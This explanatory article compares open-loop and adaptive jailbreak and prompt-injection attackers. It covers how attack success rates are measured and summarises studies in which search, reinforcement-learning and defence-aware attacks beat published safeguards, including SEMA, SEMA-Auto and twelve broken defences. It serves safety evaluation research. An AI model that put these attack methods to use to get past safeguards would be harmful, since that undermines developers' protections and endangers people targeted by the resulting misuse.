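# Open-loop and adaptive attackers in estimates of chatbot misuse risk

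## What separates an open-loop attacker from an adaptive one?

An open-loop attacker writes every message to a chatbot before the conversation begins and sends them in order, regardless of the replies. An adaptive attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message. The names come from engineering, where a heater on a timer runs open-loop and a heater with a thermostat runs closed-loop, because only the thermostat measures the room's temperature. In AI safety, the two terms describe people, or programs standing in for people, who try to get a chatbot to help with something its developer forbids, such as fraud or making a weapon.

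Developers and outside researchers test chatbots against both kinds of attacker and publish how often the attacks succeed. Readers tend to treat these success rates as estimates of how much misuse to expect. The same chatbot can look secure against one kind of attacker and weak against the other, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker the test used and whether real abusers behave that way.

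### How a chatbot refuses, and how testers count failures

A chatbot's developer first trains a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet, and the model picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. The developer then trains it to imitate good answers written by people, and adjusts it towards the answers that other people prefer when they compare pairs of its outputs. This training makes the chatbot tend to decline harmful requests, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request refused once may get an answer on another try.

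Developers also place safeguards around the model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions that the user did not write. Filters check the user's message and the model's reply, and monitoring can lead to an account ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layered systems as increasingly common but reports that attackers still get past them at a high rate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

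To find out how well the safeguards hold, testers collect a list of harmful requests, run an attack on each one, and pass the replies to a judge. The judge may be a person, a word-matching program or another language model, and it marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The share of successes is the attack success rate, or ASR. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the name misleads slightly, since testers usually report the share of *requests* that succeeded and differ over how many attacks a request may absorb. Some allow one attempt. Others allow N attempts and count the request if any of them works, which gives a figure called ASR@N. If each fresh attempt at a request works with probability $p$, at least one of N works with probability

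$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At $p$ = 1% and N = 100 that comes to 63%, and the attacker has learned nothing along the way.

The judge also makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the tester will then report

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

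Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a quantity that only a threat model can define. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes, and under what conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. One of those conditions is whether the attacker may read the replies. Errors by the judge can also distort the estimate. In one example, two chatbots each give way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured ASR is 46% for the first chatbot, where the judge mostly errs by missing successes, and 60% for the second, where it mostly errs by counting failures as successes.

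### The two attackers, formally

Suppose an attacker has a harmful request $q$ and a conversation of $T$ turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Call the messages $q_1, \dots, q_T$ and the replies $r_1, \dots, r_T$. In notation adapted from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, the open-loop attacker draws the whole sequence at once from the request alone:

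$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q).$$

The adaptive attacker draws one message at a time, from the request and everything that both sides have written so far:

$$q_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q,\; q_1, \dots, q_{t-1},\; r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

The symbol π stands for the attacker's way of choosing, which may involve chance, and the vertical bar means "given".

The chatbot works the same way against both attackers. It reads the conversation so far before each reply, so its fifth reply may depend on its second, even when the attacker is following a script that ignores the chatbot's replies.

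Some attackers draft a plan in advance but word each message as they go. The SEMA-Auto paper classes them as adaptive, since they settle the wording only after reading the previous reply. Deciding when to stop is also a form of adapting, and it can change the score. If the judge reads only the final reply, a seven-message script that draws a harmful answer at turn three and a refusal at turn seven counts as a failure, whereas an attacker who was reading the replies would have stopped at turn three and succeeded.

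The distinction between open-loop and adaptive attackers doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. A ten-turn conversation is open-loop if the attacker wrote all ten messages beforehand, and *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats "offline" or "online" writing of messages as a setting separate from the number of turns. When the attacker has only one attempt of one turn, the two definitions coincide because there is no earlier reply to read. Researchers often compare single-message attacks with adaptive attacks of many turns. These attacks differ in both length and adaptation, so a gap between their results could come from either or both.

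### Three kinds of feedback

The definitions above concern feedback *within a conversation*, where the reply at turn three shapes the message at turn four. Attackers can also learn *between attempts*. Someone might send a fixed script, read the failed transcript, and start a new conversation with a different script. Each conversation is open-loop, but the series is adaptive because the second script depends on the replies to the first. Sending the same script a hundred times is independent repetition, which helps the attacker only because the chatbot's replies vary randomly. The formula for N attempts given earlier describes that gain.

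Training complicates this distinction slightly. The script-writing model in SEMA was trained over many practice runs, in which a chatbot answered its scripts and a grader scored the final replies. During an attack it reads none of the target's replies, so it is open-loop. But if the practice chatbot and the target are the same system, the practice runs provide feedback between attempts on that target, and a fair account of the attacker's budget should include them.

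*Knowledge of the defence* does not require any replies. An attacker may learn how a filter works from a published description, redesign the attack to defeat it, and send the result as a fixed script. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning researchers have used "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. The paper calls these "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". Below, an attack designed around a known defence is called *defence-aware*, and "adaptive" still means reacting to replies.

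| Attacker | Reacts within a conversation | Learns between attempts | Knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set: the same messages for every model | No | No | No |
| One script, repeated until it works | No | No | No |
| New script after each failed attempt | No | Yes | No |
| Script designed around a known filter | No | No | Yes |
| User improvising in a single conversation | Yes | No | No |
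| Professional tester with the developer's help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two studies may both report an "adaptive attack" and share no entry in this table.

### Why the best adaptive attacker cannot do worse, and a real one can

If both attackers have the same request, the same budget of turns and attempts, the same possible messages and the same judge, the best adaptive attacker succeeds at least as often as the best open-loop attacker. This is because an adaptive attacker can ignore the replies and send any script an open-loop attacker could send, and having more options cannot lower the best available result.

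The same inequality holds across the theory of planning under uncertainty. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, write it as

$$V^{CL} \ge V^{OL},$$

where $V^{CL}$ is the best expected result for a planner that observes after every action and $V^{OL}$ the best for one that never observes. The difference between them is the value of information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, puts it as the gap between an optimal planner and a naive one that plans as if it could never update its beliefs. For an attacker, $V$ is simply the probability of success, and the value of information is the number of percentage points that reading the replies can add.

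Other mathematicians measure the benefit of adapting by the "adaptivity gap", the worst-case ratio of the best adaptive result to the best non-adaptive one. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) traces this measure to work by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák on packing items of uncertain size. It also considers planners who may adapt only a limited number of times, much as an attacker can read some replies and skip others. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Nearly Submodular Structure* (2019) proves that the gap is bounded for certain selection problems, so a fixed plan can always achieve a constant fraction of what an adaptive one does. The proof relies on a special structure in the problem, which conversations with a chatbot may not have.

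All of these results compare the best possible attacker of each kind, which testers never have. They have a program or person with particular habits, and such an attacker can do worse when reading the chatbot's replies than when ignoring them.

One reason is that an adaptive attacker has many more situations to handle. With ten possible messages a turn, there are 1,000 three-turn scripts. If each message can also draw ten different replies, Laouar and colleagues' counting rule gives a million possible histories. A program with limited training will handle many of them badly, which is part of the SEMA paper's argument for training an attacker on scripts.

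Replies can also draw an attacker away from its goal. The SEMA paper describes "intent drift", in which a mild deflection by the chatbot moves the attacker's next message towards a harmless subject and the conversation never returns. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports something similar. Its attacker was a language model that had up to ten tries per request, saw the replies that the defence released, and stopped when a classifier confirmed success. Unless the researchers held it to the original goal, the attacker softened the request on its own. The target then complied with the harmless version, and the classifier correctly recorded a failure. A scripted attacker can't drift in this way because its messages are written in advance.

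An attacker may also misjudge its own progress. Many adaptive programs consult a helper judge at every turn. The SEMA-Auto paper, by Feng and colleagues, found that a small helper judge weakens the attack because its standards differ from the final judge's.

If an adaptive attacker scores lower than a script in some test, the inequality still holds, and that attacker is far from the best adaptive one. Under equal conditions, the script's score is a minimum for what the best adaptive attacker could achieve. The practical danger is that a developer runs one weak adaptive program, sees a low ASR, and concludes that adaptive attackers as a class pose little threat.

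### A safeguard with two framings

A small example shows how much reading the replies helps an attacker. A harmful request can be framed in two ways, A and B. The safeguard blocks one of them, with equal probability, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker has two turns, one for an opening message and one to make the request in a single framing. The judge reads only the second reply.

Suppose the safeguard blocks one of two framings, A or B, and the reply to the opening message reveals which. The adaptive attacker picks the other and succeeds 100% of the time. The open-loop attacker has to choose before seeing the reply, and succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first reply reveals nothing. The adaptive attacker has to guess as well, and both succeed 50% of the time. The attackers and the safeguard's blocking rate are the same in both cases, but the advantage of adapting falls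 from 50 percentage points to zero because the first reply no longer reveals which framing is blocked.

Between these extremes, suppose the first reply points to the open framing with probability $r$, somewhere from 1/2 to 1. An attacker who follows the hint succeeds with probability $r$, a gain of $r - 1/2$ over the script. A hint that is right 70% of the time therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. An attacker who sticks to the script gains nothing, however accurate the hint. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that more information is useless to a policy that cannot change its action. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves a stricter result, that each bit of information a controller gathers can improve on the best open-loop control by at most one bit. The theorem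 measures improvement as a reduction in disorder, so it does not convert directly into success rates, but in both settings the information in the feedback limits how much it can help.

The result of the example depends on its rules. If the attacker can make the request on both turns, a success on either counts, and a failed first request does not affect the second, then a script that tries A and then B succeeds every time, and adapting adds nothing. More generally, a script can match any adaptive attacker if the attacker needs only one success and the replies reveal nothing except success or failure. The adaptive attacker needs another message only when all the earlier ones have failed, so its messages form a single list that it could have written in advance. This was partly true of the *Layered Input-Output Defense* experiment. Its loop stopped at the first success, so the attacker received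 only failure verdicts, and any advantage from adapting had to come from the wording of the replies.

Changing the rules can also widen the gap. Suppose only one of $n$ framings is open, the first reply reveals which one, and the attacker has one chance to make the request. The adaptive attacker still succeeds every time, while the script succeeds one time in $n$, so the ratio of their success rates grows without limit as $n$ increases.

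Real systems differ in how much their replies reveal. In the *Layered Input-Output Defense* tests, the attacker saw a refusal when the output check blocked an answer, but the refusal did not necessarily reveal which layer was responsible. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the system revealed less. The attacker saw only an ordinary answer, with no signal of whether the injected instruction had survived. The researchers let the attacker use their own grader to interpret each answer, because it could not have adapted otherwise. This made the test demanding, but it also gave the attacker more information than an outsider would have.

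### Attack success is not misuse risk

An ASR measures how often a given attacker succeeds on a given list of requests. Misuse risk is the expected harm from the chatbot's actual users, so it also depends on who attacks, how often they try, and what follows when they succeed.

A success rate for adaptive attackers applies only to abusers who adapt, and only to the extent that their skill is close to that of the tester's program. If most abusers paste in a message they found somewhere and leave when it fails, the open-loop success rate describes them better. The number of abusive attempts can matter more than either rate. A chatbot with a 40% success rate that receives 1,000 abusive attempts a month produces 400 harmful replies, while one with a 2% success rate that receives a million produces 20,000.

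Replies counted as harmful also vary in how harmful they are. When Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a published test set, they found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was plainly acceptable in two. Even a reply about a grave subject may have little effect. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's finding that AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, which lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons. How much this raises real-world risk remains substantially uncertain, because producing such weapons involves practical obstacles that a chatbot's answer does not remove.

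## Why does adversarial machine learning insist on adaptive attacks?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. The army should need to hide only the key, a short secret it can easily change. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Designs tend to leak and are hard to replace, so a cipher that is secure only while the enemy doesn't know its design can fail at any time, perhaps without its users finding out.

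Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, borrowed this principle. They expect anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with full knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is final, using knowledge of its design and limited only by the threat model. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a defence-aware attack. Most of the attacks described below were also adaptive in the other sense, because a program or person tried many variations and learned from the results.

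### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers insist on adaptive attacks largely because of experience with image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. An *adversarial example* is a picture that the classifier mislabels because of changes people hardly notice. An attack program usually finds one by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output (the gradient), shifting the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeating. To calculate the gradient exactly, the program needs *white-box* access, meaning access to the classifier's internal parameters.

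Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images against three attackers. One did not know the detector existed, another knew how it had been trained but had no access to the trained detector, and the last knew everything about it. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's images. The fully informed attacker succeeded against it every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than with no detector in place. The partly informed attacker, who practised on a substitute, succeeded 98% of the time, so keeping the parameters secret gave almost no protection. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against tailored attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

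A defence can stop a standard attack for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Another of the ten detectors worked on handwritten digits because those images happen to have blank borders, where standard attacks left faint marks. An attacker who knew this could leave the borders unchanged. On photographs of objects, which have no such borders, the detector found no difference between altered and ordinary pictures.

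A defence can also disrupt the attacker's search while leaving the weakness in place. Suppose a designer adds a step that makes the classifier's output jump erratically whenever a pixel changes. The gradient no longer guides the attacker towards mislabelled pictures, so the standard program fails, although there are just as many of them close by. An attacker who knows about the extra step can work around it. Athalye and colleagues named this effect *obfuscated gradients* and looked for it in nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on the effect, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken defences resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, and the strongest one they tried had left the classifier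 32.8% accurate, but Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero.

They also listed warning signs that a defence appears strong because the attack is faulty. Two of these are that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient method does not, and that attackers without internal access do better than attackers with it. As explained earlier for adaptive attackers, extra information cannot lower the best achievable success rate, so either sign means that the supposedly stronger attack is not working properly.

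Another recommendation concerned counting. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on picture $x$ and 0 if it fails. For $n$ pictures,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a}\, s(a,x)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s(a,x).$$

The right-hand side is the ASR of the best single attack. The left-hand side is the share of pictures on which at least one attack works. If two attacks each work on a different half of the pictures, the right-hand side is 50% and the left-hand side is 100%, so an attacker who can choose between them for each picture always succeeds.

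Two of the nine ICLR defences held. Their designers had trained the classifiers on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy below what the designers had claimed. The claims were modest, since the classifiers labelled only 47% and 15% of pictures correctly under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this kind of training as still robust in tests, but says it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. Some other defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only some of the alterations that are too small for people to notice.

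By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and one detector's detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero. Many designers had reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. The researchers concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless. But their results showed that a designer's statement that a defence survived an adaptive attack is little evidence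 of its robustness without details of the attack.

### Twelve defences for language models

Testing standards slipped when attention moved to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defence designers were again relying on static test sets, or on generic attack programs with small budgets. The team, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve recent defences and attacked each with the methods they expected to work best.

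They used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks, which they tried against only one defence, adapt the image method to text. In the reinforcement learning attacks, a language model wrote attacks and learned from their scores, with 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. In the search attacks, a language model revised the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was human attacks, from more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

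The paper distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker sees everything inside the model. At the middle level, the attacker sees the model's output and the probabilities it assigned to possible words. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the finished text.

Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, in which an attack succeeds if the agent follows an outsider's hidden instructions. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with an automatic judge. The researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

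| Defence | How it works | Guards against | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Prompt injection | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
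| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Prompt injection | Over 80% |
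| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, which is similar to a success rate but not the same. The results depend on the model behind the defence. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard.

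Static and adaptive results diverged widely for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran one fixed attack on their own selection of 80 scenarios. It succeeded in 35% of them against ordinary Llama and 5% against MetaSecAlign, so the training seemed to prevent six-sevenths of the successful attacks. The search attack then succeeded in 100% of scenarios against ordinary Llama and 96% against MetaSecAlign. The search could try hundreds of messages while the fixed attack had only one, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase. The training did slow the search, with the median successful attack taking 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against ordinary Llama.

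Knowing the defence gave attackers a separate advantage. Against MELON, a search program's attack success rate was 76% with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it.

In the competition, people could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but weren't told whether a defence was in place, so they were adaptive without being defence-aware. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, outperformed people and reliably found the worst cases, whereas people still find jailbreaks that programs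 miss. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works for a language model than for an image classifier.

### Eight defences against prompt injection

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reached a similar result some months earlier. They tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, and six of the eight on one built on Llama3-8B, both small models. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and knew the prompts. A program used this access to optimise a string of text that accompanied the planted instruction. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action or, for data theft, both retrieved the data and sent it out. Against every defence, attacks succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases. Without any defence or optimised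 text, the planted instructions had succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent.

One comparison in the study isolates the effect of knowing the defence better than anything in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For two defences, the researchers compared text optimised against the undefended agent with text optimised to get past the defence, using internal access to the agent in both cases. With a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text, ASR rose from 24% to 76% on Vicuna and from 22% to 61% on Llama. With a defence that paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, ASR rose from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama. The researchers acknowledge that they attacked each defence alone, though a developer might combine several, and that they did not test attackers without internal access.

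Work from 2026 finds the same weakness in newer defences, although some of the measured gaps are more convincing than others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low static attack success rates had rates as high as 50.0% under adaptive attack on a small model. But the static figure covered 420 cases, and the adaptive one covered only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. *AutoDojo* (2026) points to another problem with static tests. Its fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have earned a near-perfect score on that model.

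*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive program that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that survived was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A developer can write such a check when they know exactly which secrets must stay hidden. Dangerous advice has no fixed wording to look for, so this result does not carry over easily to chatbot misuse.

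### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in their victims as well as their attackers. A jailbreak is likely to harm people other than the user, while a prompt injection makes the system harm its own user, for example by sending out private files.

Designers have more options against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because they can distinguish the user's request from instructions in a web page or email. Some systems use this distinction to fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen, but they cautioned that the approach suits only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that nobody has yet put these and related designs through standardised,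 independent adaptive testing. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a designer cannot tell the model to trust only the user, and the safeguard has to judge the request itself.

Success is also easier to judge in prompt injection, since the agent either took the forbidden action or did not. For jailbreaks, somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when a safeguard filters replies using the same model that later serves as the judge. The filter removes every reply that the judge would classify as harmful, so the safeguard gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful replies through.

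All of Zhan and colleagues' results, and all those from the human competition, therefore concern a problem related to chatbot misuse. They are good evidence about testing methods, since the same kinds of search can attack either type of safeguard, but they are little evidence of how often a chatbot's users could obtain forbidden help. The only results in *The Attacker Moves Second* that bear directly on that question are the success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. In both cases, the attack program scored its attempts using the probabilities that the model assigned to words, which chatbot users do not normally see.

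Other jailbreak studies support the same conclusion, with similar caveats. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% ASR, with GPT-4 as the judge, on about a dozen models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. That attack also used word probabilities and could restart repeatedly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites Schwinn and Geisler's separate 100% result against Circuit Breakers. Their attack altered the numerical form in which the model receives text, which requires access that people have when they download a model but not when they type into a chatbot.

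### What a pass against fixed attacks is worth

Failing a test is stronger evidence about a defence than passing one, because one genuinely successful attack proves that the defence can be beaten. A pass shows only that the attacks in the test did not work, and its value depends on how often a weak defence would also have passed.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one defence in ten is robust, that robust defences always pass a static test, and that 90% of weak ones pass too. Bayes' rule then gives

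$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 11\%.$$

Passing the static test raises the probability that the defence is sound only from 10% to 11%. If only 20% of weak defences would pass a strong attack designed with knowledge of the defence, the same calculation gives about 36%. That is much better evidence, though still far from proof, and a badly designed "adaptive" attack may be no better than the static test.

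The studies above don't show what share of all defences is weak, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. But they show that many weak defences had passed their designers' own tests. Selective publication probably makes such passes even less informative, since designers are unlikely to publish a defence that failed them. Nearly every published defence has passed a test against fixed attacks, so readers learn very little from that result.

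A static test can still be informative when the defence fails it, and occasionally it finds more than an adaptive attack does. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive program did worse than the fixed attacks against a few weak defences because the researchers had required it to write something different from every known attack. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model playing the attacker reached an ASR of only 29% because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks, so the low figure is little evidence about the defence.

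### Why the compute is unlimited, and what that leaves out

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to learn whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. An attack that fails only because the tester stopped early does not show that the defence works. The researchers accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than any existing technology can supply. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable security. Athalye and colleagues had made the same argument about images. They wrote that a defence taking ten seconds to break is no more robust than one taking one second.

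This reasoning fits an attacker with a private copy of the model, but it fits a hosted chatbot less well because every attempt passes through the developer's servers. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, that limit is part of the safeguard, and a test that allows 800 attempts leaves out that protection. Successful searches against MetaSecAlign took a median of 37 queries, so a limit of 20 would have stopped more than half of them unless the attacker could open new accounts.

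The right test depends on what the tester wants to know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes between protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who cannot inspect it and measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision. A defence could be useful for the first purpose and still fail the worst-case test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether image defences that white-box attackers had broken might still work against weaker attackers. Nasr and colleagues say that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though their own program got past every filter they tried.

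The competition gives some idea of how much success depends on who is trying and how often. Contestants collectively beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed. The paper gives success rates for 30 combinations of model and defence. In half of them, fewer than 3% of submissions succeeded, and the highest rate was 43.7%. The rules may have lowered these rates, because contestants earned more for shorter messages and had a reason to take risks. The contestants were also volunteers competing for money at prompt injection, so these rates don't estimate ordinary misuse any more than the 100% figure does. How closely real abusers resemble the contestants or the search program is a separate empirical question.

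## How much more often do adaptive attackers succeed?

In comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, adaptive attackers' success rates ranged from slightly below those of open-loop attackers to more than 70 percentage points above them. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the comparisons held fixed. A clean test would build both attackers from the same model and give them the same requests, target, judge, and number of turns and attempts, so that they differed only in whether they could read the target's replies. Two small control experiments come close to this, but the larger studies change several of these factors at once.

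### A script-writer and its adaptive successor

The SEMA-Auto paper of October 2026 makes the broadest comparison. Feng and colleagues ran five open-loop and eight adaptive attack programs against the same five chatbots. The harmful requests came from two public lists, with all 520 from AdvBench and 159 from HarmBench. Each program had one attempt per request and no access to the chatbot's internal workings. The same judges scored every program on the final reply alone. SEMA, the script-writing program described earlier, sent seven messages regardless of the replies. SEMA-Auto, its adaptive successor, read each reply and chose when to stop, up to a limit of ten messages.

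SEMA was the best open-loop program on AdvBench, with an average ASR of 74.5%. SEMA-Auto averaged 82.6%. On HarmBench the averages were 67.4% and 82.2%. The gap varied a good deal from one target to another:

| Target | AdvBench, SEMA | AdvBench, SEMA-Auto | HarmBench, SEMA | HarmBench, SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.6% | 87.1% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
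| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.3% | 89.2% | 80.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 83.1% | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.8% | 76.0% | 43.4% | 66.7% |

Reading the replies helped least on Llama 3.1 8B, which both programs had trained against. The script-writer was 1.5 points ahead there on AdvBench. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the adaptive program led by more than 20 points on both lists.

SEMA's training explains this pattern. SEMA practiced against Llama, so feedback from that model had shaped its scripts before the test. Reading Llama's replies during the test could therefore add little to what SEMA had learned in training. DeepSeek's model presumably responds differently, and only a program that reads the replies can adjust to the difference.

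Adaptive attackers can read a chatbot's replies, but they don't necessarily use them well. The success rate of TRACE, another adaptive program that trained against Llama, fell from 62.9% on Llama to 21.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a steeper drop than SEMA's. On AdvBench, SEMA's average was higher than those of all seven adaptive programs compared with SEMA-Auto, which ranged from 15% to 54%. The other four open-loop programs ranged from 10% to 33%. On HarmBench, TRACE scored half a point higher than SEMA, but it had an advantage because the classifier it used to decide when to stop also judged the results. Programs of the same kind differ from each other far more than SEMA differs from SEMA-Auto, so comparing an arbitrary open-loop program with an arbitrary adaptive one reveals very little about the value of adapting.

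The original SEMA paper reported a wider lead over adaptive rivals. On AdvBench, SEMA's success rate averaged 80.1% across three targets, compared with 39.9% for the best adaptive program. However, the adaptive programs had held their conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, or in one case GPT-4o, and Feng and colleagues then tried the resulting messages on the other targets. Against Llama and Qwen, these programs were in effect sending scripts written for a different chatbot. The results on GPT-4.1 mini are a fairer comparison, and SEMA still led there by 83.3% to 48.5%.

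### What else separates SEMA from SEMA-Auto

Some of the 8-point gap on AdvBench may come from the different language models the two programs run on, rather than from reading replies. SEMA uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the main version of SEMA-Auto uses a Qwen model with 7 billion. When Feng and colleagues built SEMA-Auto on a model with 3 billion parameters, its AdvBench average was 74.7%, level with SEMA's. With 14 billion parameters, it was 83.8%. Changing the underlying model can thus move the result by about as much as the gap between the two programs.

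Some of the gap also arises because SEMA didn't always stop after getting a harmful answer, and sometimes ended with a reply that the judge marked as harmless. If a harmful answer at any turn counts as a success, SEMA leads SEMA-Auto on AdvBench by 88.6% to 87.0%, but still trails it on HarmBench by 83.8% to 88.8%. This way of counting favours SEMA, since its longer conversations give it more chances. But it may be a better measure of the harm that matters, because a person who has read a dangerous answer can still use it after the chatbot gives a harmless reply.

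### GPT-6 Astra and other recent models

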